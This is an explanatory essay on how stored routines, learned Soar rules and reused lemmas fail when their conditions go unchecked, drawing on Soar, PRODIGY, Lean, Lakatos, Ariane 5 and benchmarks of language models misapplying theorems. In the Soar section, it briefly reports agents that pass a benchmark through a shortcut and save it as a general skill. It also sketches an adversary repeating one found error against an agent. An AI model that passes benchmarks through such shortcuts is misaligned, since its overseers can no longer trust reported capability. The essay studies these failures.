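# How learned routines and reused lemmas fail on rare, changing and adversarial inputs

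## What a compressed procedure is and when it counts as correct

A compressed procedure is a stored shortcut that gives the result of earlier reasoning without repeating it. A driver's habitual way home is one, and so is a theorem that a mathematician cites without proving it again. Software agents built on large language models, which browse the web and write code over many steps, can also save a method that worked and reuse it for a similar job. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of these saved skills, that without such a store, an agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times works out the next fix from scratch. The shortcut saves time by skipping the reasoning, so it can give a wrong result wherever the reasoning would have come out differently.

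Suppose an agent has learned to shop at the lowest total price, and a customer wants almonds and rice crackers. The agent searches for each, throws out items that only look right, finds the cheapest of each kind and adds the two prices. Cao (2026) gave a small language model a routine of this sort in *Procedural Memory Under Change*, and the prices here come from one of the tasks. Almonds cost $4, $6, $7.50 or $9, and rice crackers cost $4, $6, $7 or $8.50. The agent picks the two $4 items and reports $8, which is right. Then the shop takes $5 off for anyone who buys the $6 almonds together with the $6 crackers. The cheapest basket now costs 6 + 6 − 5 = $7, but the routine still gives $8, even though every step runs as before and the addition is correct.

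The stored shopping method is a routine, meaning a compressed procedure that produces an action or an answer. Habits, compiled rules, an agent's saved skills and a neural network's learned patterns are also routines. A lemma is a compressed procedure that states a reusable result of the form "if these hypotheses hold, this conclusion follows." The shopping routine relies on this lemma: if almonds a cost p(a), crackers r cost q(r), and every basket costs exactly p(a) + q(r), then the shopper can choose each item separately, and the lowest total is min p + min q. General reasoning means working a case out from its own facts, by search, planning, proof or step-by-step deliberation. In the shop, that would mean pricing all sixteen pairs and choosing the cheapest.

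The routine's applicability condition is what must be true of a case for the routine to give the right result. For discounts one can work it out exactly. Let d(a, r) be the discount on a pair. The sum of the two minima is the true lowest total as long as, for every pair,

d(a, r) ≤ [p(a) − min p] + [q(r) − min q].

For the routine to be correct, no pair's discount can be larger than the extra amount that pair costs over the two cheapest items. The two $6 items cost $4 more than the two $4 items, but their discount is $5, so the routine's choice costs $1 more than the best one. A $3 discount would not have caused an error, because the bundle would then cost $9, compared with $8 for the two $4 items.

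The condition also involves quantities. The routine in Cao's experiment has no step for them, so for an order of four units at $2 and three at $3 it would give $5 instead of $17. Its warnings against relying on button positions and storing old prices cover changes in page layout and price, but not discounts.

A routine also has a trigger, the set of features that actually cause it to run. In Cao's text, the trigger is the stated goal of finding the minimum total cost for several product types, and the discounted order fits that description perfectly. Similarity to the task and past success are common reasons for reusing a stored method, but neither guarantees that it is useful now. According to *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026), earlier memory systems generally give the agent the selected experience without explicitly testing whether its assumptions still hold.

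Jiang and colleagues include such a test in their definition of a skill, which is a tuple S = (C, π, T, R). C takes the current observations and the agent's goal and returns 1 (use the skill) or 0 (do not). The policy π chooses actions, T determines when to stop, and R is the interface through which other programs call the skill. They call C the applicability condition, but it is better described as a guard, a test of an applicability condition that runs before or during a routine. The condition itself is a fact about the case, and the agent can get it wrong when it computes C. For example, a test on the product list will miss the discount if it appears only at the checkout.

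### Soar's standard of correctness

The most exact standard for judging a routine comes from Soar, a cognitive architecture (a fixed software framework for building agents with human-like abilities) that dates from the early 1980s. A Soar agent acts on if-then rules until they fall short or conflict. It then reaches what Soar's designers call an impasse and turns to slower reasoning, such as planning ahead or comparing the options one at a time. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes how the agent compiles the result into a new rule, whose conditions come from a trace of the reasoning. In a similar case later, the new rule fires and no impasse arises, so a single rule firing can replace hundreds.

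*Procedural Knowledge Learning*, part of Soar's documentation, defines a learned rule as correct if, with the rule switched off, the agent would reach the impasse again, go through the same reasoning, and arrive at exactly the result the rule produces.

In the shop example, suppose the agent originally compared whole baskets, found that the two cheapest items always made the cheapest basket, and stored the routine "add the two minima". Without the routine, the agent compares baskets in the discounted shop and finds one for $7. The routine gives $8, so it fails.

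The shopping routine is over-general because it also fires when the original reasoning would not have produced its result. An over-specific rule fires too rarely. If the shopping routine ran only on pages with no discount, it would not run on the page with the harmless $3 discount. Soar used to learn rules that were far too specific. In version 9.4, a rule for subtracting one column of digits applied only to the digits in the example it was learned from, and one arithmetic agent accumulated 1,263 such rules. The same agent learns 8 in version 9.6.

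These two faults have different consequences. When an over-specific rule fails to fire and no other rule covers the case, a Soar agent reaches an impasse and reasons the case out. The agent loses time but still gets whatever answer the reasoning would give. This reasoning is a fallback, the general term for reasoning or other safe behaviour that takes over when an agent sets a routine aside. When an over-general rule fires, it can settle the decision on its own, in which case there is no impasse and the agent never reaches the fallback.

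Every over-general rule is incorrect by Soar's standard, but a rule can also be incorrect because it does the wrong thing in the right situations. For example, several facts may each support the same intermediate conclusion, from which the original reasoning draws a single result. The learned rule can fire once for each fact and produce that result several times.

The standard applies only if the agent would reach the same result by repeating the reasoning. If the agent chose between options at random, a rule has no single result to match, so Soar does not keep it. Laird mentions a plan to admit such rules once enough experience shows that they are very probably correct. Something similar seems necessary for language models, which usually generate text with some randomness and may reason differently on each attempt.

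A larger limitation is that the standard measures fidelity to the original reasoning, which may itself have been wrong. Laird says the learned rules are "correct relative to the reasoning in the substate", the workspace that Soar opens at an impasse. If the agent's knowledge of shops never included discounts, it would still reason its way to $8 with the routine switched off. The routine would therefore meet the standard even though the customer overpays.

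Soar's developers knew about this problem early. Laird et al. (1990) noted in *Correcting and Extending Domain Knowledge Using Outside Guidance* that explanation-based learning, in which a system generalises from its own explanation of an example, needs a complete and correct theory of the domain. Bad rules are also hard to remove, because Soar's learning mechanism does not modify existing rules (Laird, 1988, *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar*). Laird's remedy was to correct the agent's decisions and leave the faulty rule in place. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes current versions of the problem. An agent may succeed at a task through a shortcut specific to one benchmark and store the workflow as a general skill, or it may save a reasoning template that contains a flawed assumption. The stored procedure omits the evidence that justified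 it, which makes the flaw harder to find later.

A routine's two possible faults need different repairs. If the routine departs from sound reasoning, the agent can set it aside and reason through the case. If the routine accurately reproduces bad reasoning, reasoning the same way again would repeat the mistake, so the agent needs new information.

### Mismatch, error and routine-caused error

A mismatch is a case in which an applicability condition fails. The discounted shop is a mismatch for the shopping routine whatever the agent does there. An error is a wrong final result. Cao distinguishes both from an error that the routine caused, and fairly complains that people often confuse the three.

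A mismatch does not always lead to an error. The agent may read the routine, notice the discount anyway and answer $7. An error is also not proof that the routine caused it, even if the answer matches the routine's output of $8, because an agent with no stored routine might overlook the discount too. The routine caused the error only if the agent would have got the case right without it. Testing this requires running the same agent on the same case without the routine.

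Comparing a model's answers with and without a stored routine can leave the cause of an error unclear. In one early trial in Cao's study, the order was for four units of almonds and three of rice crackers, and the cheapest basket cost $20.00. The model answered $20.00 without the routine and $36.80 with it. The routine's instructions were to take the cheapest valid item, but the model chose almonds at $7.40 when others cost $3.20. A second version of the routine, which spelled out how to handle quantities, led to the same $36.80. Cao recorded one answer per condition, and follow-up trials did not establish a recurring pattern, so the cause remains unknown.

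A firmer causal claim would require comparing error rates with and without the routine across many cases. Even then, the difference would be a net effect, since a routine can prevent some errors while causing others.

Like Soar's test, this comparison involves switching the routine off. Soar's test only checks whether the results with and without the routine agree, but showing that the routine caused an error also requires knowing which results are correct. The agent that has never heard of discounts, for example, reports $8 both with and without the routine. That answer is wrong, but the routine did not cause the error, because the agent's own reasoning gives the same answer.

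### Rare, changed and adversarial inputs

A routine that is wrong in some cases can still have an excellent record. How well that record predicts later performance depends on assumptions about the new cases. In *A Research Agenda*, Goodfellow (2019) names two that most machine learning relies on: new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, and each case arises independently of the others. People who read an average often add a third assumption, that a high average means good results on every kind of case. Rare inputs, drift and adversarial inputs each undermine a different one of these three assumptions.

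A rare input belongs to a kind that seldom turns up. Suppose that one order in a hundred carries a discount large enough to matter, and that the shopping routine is right on all the others. Average accuracy weights each group of cases by how common the group is:

0.99 × 100% + 0.01 × 0% = 99%.

*Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) uses worst-group accuracy for this reason. This is the lowest accuracy of any group, which in the shop is zero. Both of Goodfellow's assumptions hold in this example. Next month's orders will look like last month's, and 99% correctly forecasts the routine's overall accuracy, but not its accuracy for a customer with a discounted order.

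Drift is a change in the surroundings or the goal that makes a once-correct procedure wrong. If the shop begins a season of promotions and forty orders in a hundred carry a decisive discount, the unchanged routine's accuracy falls to 60%. The 99% applied to the old distribution of orders, and new orders no longer come from it. The goal can also change while prices stay the same, for example when the customer starts to care about the price per gram.

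An adversarial input is one that somebody chooses in order to make the procedure fail. Imagine a shopkeeper who wants shopping agents to overpay and who can watch what they buy. The shopkeeper could invent strange new offers, which would change the distribution. Goodfellow's argument is that an attacker can manage without this, simply by finding one mistake and repeating it, and the cases are then no longer independent. If a routine errs on a fraction r of ordinary cases, an attacker who tries ordinary cases at random needs 1/r tries on average to find an error. Against a routine that always treats the same case the same way, the error rate over m cases then comes to about

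(m − 1/r) / m.

With an ordinary error rate of r = 0.01 and 10,000 orders, the shopkeeper spends about 100 orders finding a bundle that the agents get wrong, then shows that bundle to every agent afterwards. The routine is therefore wrong on about 99% of the shopkeeper's orders, even though it is right on 99% of ordinary ones. Halving the ordinary error rate would lengthen the search to about 200 orders, but the agents would still get the other 9,800 wrong.

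## How conditions are lost when reasoning is turned into a rule

The shopkeeper's trick works because the shopping routine runs without checking for discounts. An agent can lose this kind of check when it turns its reasoning into a rule. Soar is a good system for observing this because it can record every rule that fires during the reasoning, and a user can step through the record afterwards.

Soar's designers call the process chunking and the learned rules chunks. Chunking closely resembles explanation-based learning, although *Mapping Explanation-Based Generalization onto Soar*, by Rosenbloom and Laird, describes the two as similar rather than identical. In explanation-based learning, the explanation is a proof that an example belongs to a category, and the learner keeps the facts that the proof used. Steven Minton built such a learner into PRODIGY, a planning program. Zito-Wolf's *Book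 Review* (1991) says Minton defined the task as finding an explanation's weakest preconditions, the least that must be true for the same explanation to hold. If the explanation is complete, the learned rule has every condition it needs. Soar's explanation is its record of the rules that fired, so the learned rule can lack a condition whenever the reasoning depended on something outside that record.

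### From an impasse to a rule

When an agent reaches an impasse, Soar opens a subgoal with its own workspace. Rules that fire there use facts from before the impasse to produce intermediate facts. As soon as a rule adds a fact to the situation outside the subgoal, Soar treats that fact as a result and builds a new rule for it.

To find the conditions, Soar works backwards from the result. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, illustrate this with a schematic case. Facts A to F exist before the impasse. In the subgoal, one rule uses A and B to produce G. Two others use C, D, E and F to produce H and I, and a fourth combines H and I into the result, J. Starting from J, Soar finds that the rule behind it needed H and I. Both of these came from inside the subgoal, so Soar goes back another step and reaches C,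 D, E and F, which were there beforehand. The new rule is

C and D and E and F → J.

The rule's conditions leave out A and B because G played no part in producing J. This omission is correct, and chunks get most of their generality from such omissions. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) gives an example from the Eight Puzzle, a 3-by-3 frame with eight numbered tiles and one blank cell. The agent learned a rule for moving the blank to the centre. The rule has no conditions on which tile has to move or where the other tiles are, because the agent never examined those facts in its reasoning.

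How widely a Soar rule applies also depends on how far Soar generalises the facts that remain. The 1985 version replaced the labels of particular objects with variables but left constants as they were. Constants also made the arithmetic agent's 1,263 rules in version 9.4 so narrow. One of these rules, printed in Soar's documentation, fits a problem such as 500 − 137. It requires the top digits 5, 0 and 0, with a 7 under the last 0, and it writes 3 in that column. The rule would work again for 500 − 267 but not for 600 − 137.

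Soar's older algorithm recorded only the values that had matched. A 0 and a 7 alone don't show whether the reasoning needed a 7 or just a bottom digit larger than the top one. The version 9.6 algorithm also records the variables and tests in the rules that fired. If one rule produces a fact and another tests it, Soar links their variables because they refer to the same object. If either rule specifies a fixed value at that point, the new rule keeps the value. Soar also stores restrictions on the variables, such as "less than 7" or "different from y", and adds them to the new rule.

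The new subtraction rule therefore has variables in place of digits and applies only when three comparisons hold. The top digit must be smaller than the bottom one, the top digit of the next column must be less than 1, and the top digit of the column after that must be at least 1. This covers 603 − 258 as well as 500 − 137, which helps explain why the agent now needs only 8 rules. Without the comparisons, the rule would borrow in columns that don't need it.

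Some conditions cannot be expressed in a learned rule. Suppose one rule adds two numbers and another accepts the sum only if it is below 5. Soar's rule language cannot express "x + y is less than 5", so the learned rule instead tests for the specific numbers it was learned from. A rule learned from 1 and 2 is correct, but it fires only on 1 and 2.

### Reasons missing from the record

Reasoning often depends on the absence of a fact, and a rule that never fired leaves no record. Suppose a shopping agent has to avoid a customer's allergens, and uses two rules in its subgoal:

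- **Check:** if a product contains an ingredient on the customer's allergy list, mark it unsafe.
- **Approve:** if a product is the kind the customer ordered and has no unsafe mark, approve it.

The customer is allergic to peanuts and orders crackers. The first crackers contain only rice and salt, so Check does not fire, and Approve then does. Soar traces the approval back to the product's kind and the customer's order. It has nothing to trace for the missing mark. The learned rule is:

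If a product is the kind the customer ordered, approve it.

The next crackers contain peanut oil. The agent applies the learned rule and approves them immediately, without running Check. If the rule were switched off, the agent would reach the impasse, mark the crackers unsafe and withhold approval.

To restore the missing condition, Soar would have to work out every way an unsafe mark could have appeared and exclude them all. Its developers have no general method for this. Soar does keep a negative test in the learned rule if the test concerns something that existed before the subgoal. Laird and colleagues had already built this distinction into the 1985 version. The programmer could therefore rewrite Approve to test the ingredient list directly, and the learned rule would include that test.

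Soar can also reject every rule whose reasoning tested for the absence of something in the subgoal. This filter is off by default because some of these tests are harmless, and in some agents they are so common that the filter would prevent all learning. According to Zito-Wolf, PRODIGY's learner leaves a negated test unexpanded when it forms a new rule. That presumably preserves the condition, but PRODIGY then has to evaluate the test each time.

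Conditions can also be lost when an agent chooses between options. In Soar, each possible step is an operator, and some rules express preferences between operators. By default, chunking ignores most of the reasoning behind these preferences. Soar's designers traditionally assumed that preferences would help an agent find a correct result sooner, and that the tests for correctness would be elsewhere. Programmers do not always follow this design. In the shop, one rule might propose every packet of almonds, while another prefers the cheaper of any two. The agent puts the cheapest packet in the basket, but because price appears only in the preference rule, Soar could learn "if a product is almonds, put it in the basket", whatever the price. A setting makes Soar trace the relevant preferences too, but it slows the agent down and is off by default.

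A result can also depend on the agent having tried everything. Suppose an agent looks at every packet and concludes that no cheaper one exists. A convenient way to program this is to let the agent run out of operators and reach another impasse, which a rule then treats as the sign that the search is finished. The conclusion depends on that impasse rather than on any earlier fact, so a rule learned from it would have no conditions. Soar rejects such a rule, but the conclusion remains in memory, and a later rule that uses it will lack the condition that the search was complete. The programmer can add a special test, which the documentation calls "a bit of a hack", to stop Soar from learning from this reasoning or from later results that depend on it.

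Recalled knowledge creates a similar problem. An agent might recall from long-term memory that a shop offers free delivery and use this to choose where to buy. Soar treats anything recalled directly into the subgoal as local to it, so free delivery does not become a condition of the learned rule. If the shop starts charging for delivery and the agent updates its memory, the old rule will still fire. Chunking also has no access to the reasons for a recall, so the rule can be wrong even when the stored fact has not changed. Soar may have recalled that fact because it was the most active one at the time, and might recall a different one in a later case.

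Some programmers use this omission deliberately. For example, an agent that learns from instructions should eventually be able to act without rereading them, so its learned rule should not require the instruction to be in memory. But the rule can then also lose the conditions that tie it to the task. Soar's developers therefore advise programmers to test the corresponding features of the situation outside the subgoal, so that those features become conditions of the rule.

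Random choices are different because no extra condition could make the rule correct. An agent that picks at random between two routes that seem equally good can go left or right on the same facts. Soar flags choices that an agent makes at random, through numerical preferences or through reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape its choices. If the backward trace reaches a flagged choice, Soar does not keep the rule. This is cautious, since always going left would do no harm if both routes were equally short.

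### The cost of checking conditions

An agent has to check a rule's conditions before it can use the rule. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, say that learning is worthwhile only if the total benefit of applying the knowledge outweighs the total effort of testing whether it applies. Otherwise the agent can be slower after learning than before. Kim (1996), in *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, calls this the utility problem and credits Minton with identifying it.

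Minton's remedy was to measure each rule's utility in use, meaning the average search effort it saves minus the effort of using it. PRODIGY discarded rules that took more effort than they saved, and typically kept about 20% of the rules it learned. With the remaining rules, it solved test problems in three domains two to three times faster, close to its speed with hand-written rules. Zito-Wolf notes that these measurements can mislead, because poor rules may reduce the savings that the program attributes to good ones. The speedup also depends on the kind of problem. *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* attributes PRODIGY's success to nonrecursive explanations, which don't have to explain a concept in terms of itself.

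Tambe and colleagues measured how long Soar spent matching, or comparing rules with the facts in memory. Across eight tasks, learning reduced the number of actions by a factor of about 5 to 14, but total matching time did not improve in four of them. In the worst case, a magic-square puzzle, the agent needed 6.6 times fewer actions but spent 25 times as long matching for each, so matching took four times as long overall.

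One of their examples shows where the time goes. An agent has to reach a point four steps away on a grid, and each point has four neighbours. With guidance on which way to go, the original reasoning produces four partial matches per step, or 16 in all. The agent then learns a rule that applies whenever any path of length four leads to the destination. To match its conditions, Soar follows every possible path from the starting point:

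4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 partial matches.

Matching a rule is a single, exhaustive step that cannot use the guidance that kept the original search short. Kim and Rosenbloom (1996) describe earlier work that traced part of the utility problem to this loss of search-control knowledge. Leaving out preferences can therefore make a rule slow as well as over-general.

Tambe and colleagues' solution was to restrict how programmers represent a task. Each grid point has separate up, down, left and right connections instead of a single "connected" relation. The learned rule then describes one route, such as up, right, up, right, and needs only four partial matches. But it covers fewer cases, so on a large grid the agent needs 25 of these rules to cover as much as the general rule.

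The narrower rules can still be much faster. With the original representation, the Eight Puzzle took 28.7 seconds before learning and 34.6 seconds with 11 learned rules. With the restricted representation, the time fell from 26.7 to 8.9 seconds, even though the agent needed 86 rules for the same coverage. In a tree-shaped problem where each destination has exactly one path, however, covering every destination with narrow rules takes as much matching as using one general rule. Expensive chunks were also uncommon, occurring in only the four tasks out of several dozen in Soar's history.

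Designers may remove conditions to make rules faster to match. Laird and colleagues dropped conditions that barely restricted the match, including some about neighbouring cells in the Eight Puzzle that together implied the blank was moving to the centre, the only cell with four neighbours. They accepted a slightly higher risk of over-general rules in exchange for faster matching, and reported that this had never caused a problem in practice. Tambe and colleagues also tried leaving out certain preference conditions, because those conditions multiplied the partial matches.

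Keeping a condition can also make a rule faster, because a condition that rules out many partial matches early can save more time than it takes to check. Kim divided chunking into a series of steps and looked for those that increased the computation needed to match the learned rule. One of these steps removed search control, so the revised algorithm extends the trace to include it. Together with the other changes, this made the agent consistently faster after learning than before in the domains Kim tested.

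### What carries over to neural networks

A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, with no explicit list of conditions, so Soar's failures cannot occur in the same form. The way networks learn suggests some close counterparts, but the argument for them is by analogy, and experiments would be needed to show how often each one matters.

Suppose a network learns to approve products by copying the agent that checks for allergens. If no order in the training data involved an allergen, a network that ignores ingredients fits the data as well as one that checks them. The same condition is missing in Soar, but for a different reason. Training on enough rejected products could teach the network to check ingredients, whereas more approvals would not help in Soar because every trace would have the same gap.

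A weaker form of the preference problem also occurs in networks. Training only on final purchases doesn't show a network why the agent chose each packet, but the network may learn the pattern from many examples if the input includes prices. It can also learn to answer that no cheaper packet exists without doing the search that would justify the answer. The problem of outdated knowledge carries over more directly, because a fact that influenced the weights during training can still affect answers after it has changed.

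Random choices cause less trouble. If an agent goes left half the time, a network that learns to predict the probabilities of its choices can reproduce the even split, while a single Soar rule that always goes left cannot.

Unlike a rule matcher, a standard neural network mostly does not slow down when it learns to check another feature, because it does the same amount of arithmetic for any input of a given size. However, it also produces an output for every input, so it has no equivalent of a narrow Soar rule that fails to fire and leaves the agent at an impasse. Its designers have to provide any fallback separately. They also cannot read its conditions directly, as they can with a chunk, and usually have to infer them by changing the input and observing whether the answer changes.

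## Lemmas whose conditions go unchecked

Researchers have to infer a network's conditions from its behaviour, but a lemma's conditions are written down. The shopping lemma's only hypothesis is that every basket costs exactly the sum of its two item prices. A person can read this, forget it and use the conclusion anyway. Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle prevent this mistake. In these programs, people write statements and proofs in a formal language, and a built-in checker accepts a proof only if every step follows.

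To apply the lemma to a particular shop in Lean, the user must first prove that the shop satisfies the hypothesis. If the two $6 items cost $7 together, the user would have to prove that 7 = 12. Lean rejects every attempt, so the user needs a different argument, such as comparing all sixteen baskets.

Ye, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *ProofEvolve*, apply the same rule in an automated prover that combines a language model with Lean. Their system stores each proved result in the form

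∀x, A₁ → A₂ → … → Aₘ → C,

which means that for any objects x, the conclusion C follows once all the hypotheses A₁ to Aₘ hold. The language model can propose a stored result when its conclusion matches the current goal. Lean then looks for a proof of each hypothesis in the new setting, and any hypothesis without one becomes a new goal. An unsuitable lemma costs time but cannot produce a false theorem.

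Lean also checks each lemma when ProofEvolve creates it. ProofEvolve takes a result from inside a longer proof, replaces the particular objects with variables, and turns every hypothesis that the proof used into an explicit premise. It then sends the general statement and its proof back to Lean, which would reject a lemma that lacked a premise its proof needs. Soar generalizes traces into rules in a similar way, but it can lose a condition unnoticed, as with the allergen check.

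The guarantee covers only finished proofs. Lean lets users add axioms and leave placeholders for missing parts of a proof. Ye and colleagues therefore counted a theorem as solved only if its proof had no placeholders, and they checked which axioms each proof relied on.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the intended one. Mathematicians often leave assumptions unstated, such as that a ring is commutative or a set is nonempty. A language model that translates their theorem into Lean has to fill in these assumptions, and *AIProver* (2026) points out that the model gets no signal when it fills them in wrong.

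*Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of graduate algebra problems in Lean, describes translations that pass every automatic check but still express the wrong mathematics, perhaps because of a flipped quantifier or a weakened hypothesis. Among models that translated each problem in one attempt, Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B produced the most files that passed every check. It also produced unfaithful statements more often than GPT-5.

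Adding a hypothesis is a more dangerous mistake than dropping one. If the translator drops a hypothesis that the theorem needs, the statement becomes false and nobody can prove it. An extra hypothesis makes the theorem easier to prove, so someone may prove it and readers may mistake it for the original.

Adding hypotheses to a theorem can leave it with no cases to apply to. Suppose the translator adds to the shopping lemma the assumption that at least one basket costs less than the sum of its prices. The hypotheses then require every basket to cost exactly the sum and at least one to cost less. No shop meets both conditions, so Lean will accept a proof that the cheapest basket costs $1, or any other amount. Logicians call such a theorem vacuously true, and *Lean-GAP* has a separate label for vacuous translations. Nobody can apply the lemma to a real shop, because that would require proving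 two contradictory hypotheses. It becomes harmful when someone counts it as evidence that the shopping method works. Finding one example that satisfies all the hypotheses rules out this fault.

Checking the rest of the translation requires comparing the Lean statement with the original. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) counts a Lean statement as faithful to a research paper only if their hypotheses, quantifiers, domains, parameter restrictions and conclusions agree. Language models judge whether they do, so even when Lean has verified a proof, confidence that it proves the paper's result can still depend on an informal judgement.

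### Euler's formula and the guilty lemma

In ordinary mathematical writing, nobody has to prove a lemma's hypotheses at each use, and some hypotheses may be missing from the statement altogether. The philosopher Imre Lakatos built *Proofs and Refutations*, first published as a series of articles in 1963 and 1964, around one such case. Euler's formula concerns a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces. If it has V vertices, E edges and F faces, then

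V − E + F = 2.

For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

Lakatos writes the book as a classroom dialogue, and the teacher begins with a proof that goes back to Cauchy. The teacher imagines the solid as hollow with a rubber surface, removes one face and stretches the rest flat, which lowers V − E + F by one. The teacher then draws diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total does not change. Next, the teacher removes the triangles one by one from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face, so the total still does not change. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the original solid must have had 2.

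The pupils then produce solids for which the formula fails. One is a picture frame, a square ring with mitred corners, which has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces:

16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

The proof fails for the frame at the first step, because a surface with a hole through the middle will not stretch flat after one face is removed. The proof relied on a lemma that every polyhedron flattens in this way. Lakatos calls a lemma that fails like this the guilty lemma.

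The pupils consider several repairs. They could define "polyhedron" to exclude the frame, which Lakatos calls monster-barring, but this saves the formula without explaining what went wrong. They could also restrict the theorem to convex solids, those without dents or holes. That is safe, but it excludes many solids for which the formula holds, much as Soar's over-specific subtraction rules excluded most subtraction problems. Lakatos prefers to make the lemma that failed a condition of the theorem, which then covers only polyhedra that can be flattened after a face is removed. This condition comes from the proof and excludes the frame because the proof does not work for it.

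One added condition may not be enough. A cube with a smaller cube standing in the middle of its top face does flatten, but its vertices minus edges plus faces equal 16 − 24 + 11 = 3, not 2. The proof fails at the diagonals because the top face is a ring, and a line from its inner edge to its outer edge cuts the ring open without dividing it in two. The theorem therefore also needs the condition that every diagonal divides a face in two.

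A plain cylinder is harder to deal with because it meets the written condition and still breaks the formula. If it counts as a polyhedron, it has no vertices, two circular edges and three faces, which gives 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 instead of 2. With no vertices to connect, it has no diagonals, so the condition that every diagonal divides a face is vacuously true. The proof also depends on the faces having corners, which the condition doesn't state.

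Lakatos's method, like Soar's, works backwards from a result to the conditions behind it, but the counterexample reveals assumptions that nobody recorded. Its weakness is that somebody has to think of the counterexample first. Lean would have rejected Cauchy's proof for the picture frame because it requires a proof of the flattening step, but the author would still have had to decide what counts as a polyhedron.

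### Two engineering failures

Engineers also reuse arguments without rechecking the assumptions they depend on. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket left its flight path and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, published that July by an inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the accident to the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The unit's software was largely the same as on Ariane 4.

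The software converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On this flight the number was too large, so the conversion failed and the unit shut down. Its backup had shut down an instant earlier for the same reason. The main computer then read the unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

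The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's load below 80% of its capacity, reasoning that these variables either had physical limits or had a large margin of safety. In effect, they relied on a lemma that the value fits into 16 bits if the rocket flies like an Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

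The board found no justification for the decision in the source code, so an engineer reading the program would have seen an unprotected conversion and no stated assumption to check. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. The failed calculation was not needed after lift-off. It aligned the unit before launch and kept running for some time afterwards only because that had once made it easier to restart an interrupted Ariane 4 countdown.

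In 2006, Joshua Bloch described a smaller failure of the same kind in a note for Google, *Nearly All Binary Searches and Mergesorts Are Broken*. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle and discarding the half that cannot contain it. The version Bloch wrote for Java's standard library computed the middle position as (low + high) / 2. Jon Bentley uses the same step in his textbook *Programming Pearls*, in a program he argues is correct.

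The step is sound for ordinary integers, since the average of two numbers always lies between them. But Java's standard integers stop at 2,147,483,647 and wrap round to negative values. If low is 1,200,000,000 and high is 1,400,000,000, the middle should be 1,300,000,000, but the sum wraps round to −1,694,967,296, half of which is −847,483,648. Lists have no negative positions, so the program fails.

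The error occurs only in lists of about a billion items or more, and it went unnoticed in the Java library for about nine years. Bloch fixed it by computing low + (high − low) / 2, which avoids the large sum. A proof assistant would have caught the error only if the user had described Java's integers accurately. If the user had modeled them as unlimited integers, Lean would have accepted a valid proof that didn't apply to the actual Java program.

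### Theorems that language models misapply

When language models write proofs in ordinary prose, no checker enforces the hypotheses of the theorems they use. In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 200 proof problems and sorted the failures by type. One type, "hidden assumption", means applying a theorem or an operation without establishing its hypotheses, such as differentiating a function that is known only to be continuous. No model got more than 60% of the proofs right, and prompting the models to reflect on specific kinds of failure did not solve the problem. Another language model graded the proofs, and it sometimes marked a proof incomplete for citing an unfamiliar theorem, even when the theorem applied.

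Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted errors in a similar category in *AdvancedMathBench*. They tested models on 245 university-level problems and graded the proofs with a verifier trained on expert annotations. The best model, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, succeeded on 64.5% of the undergraduate problems and 48.9% of those at doctoral qualifying level. Of its 94 failed proofs, 12 (about 13%) had "assumption errors". A weaker model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, had them in 17 of its 177 failed proofs (about 10%).

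These errors are a minority, since GPT-5.5 failed far more often by taking a wrong approach to the problem (41 cases). Their share of failures was no lower for the stronger model, though the numbers are small. The category also includes premises that the model made up, so the rate for misapplied theorems alone could be well below 13%. It could also be higher, because a grader might record an unchecked hypothesis as an unjustified leap, which belongs to another category.

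When GPT-5.5 itself graded proofs, it wrongly accepted 112 invalid ones, only one of which had an assumption error. Models may spot such errors easily once they look for them, or the test set may have contained few.

A more direct test is to give a model a lemma that looks suitable but has a precondition that doesn't hold. In *Reliable Use of Lemmas via Eligibility Reasoning and Section-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) created such cases by changing mathematical statements just enough to break a precondition of the lemma. They also trained models to answer separately whether the lemma's preconditions hold and whether its conclusion would help. A model should use the lemma only if both answers are yes.

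The results for one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, show how much depends on the training examples:

| Training | Ordinary cases (NaturalProofs) | Broken preconditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 71.9% |
| Full method, no broken preconditions in training | 93.2% | 19.1% |
| Full method, broken preconditions included | 88.2% | 87.8% |

Training without the broken cases made the model much better at ordinary judgements and much worse at noticing when a lemma did not apply. Anyone who looked only at the ordinary cases would have chosen this version. It had probably learned to recognise lemmas on the same topic as the problem, which is a good guide unless someone has altered the hypotheses. The network that approves crackers without checking the ingredients has the same gap in its training data.

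Training on the broken cases helped less when the model gave both answers together at the end instead of completing one check before the next. It then reached only 73.1% on broken preconditions. The full method did little for whole problems. Qwen's score rose from 59.5% to 62.4% on one set of altered problems but fell from 55% to 53% on a set of inequalities. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes reaches the right answer by luck, using a lemma that doesn't apply, and that a stricter model loses those successes. All four models in the study had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

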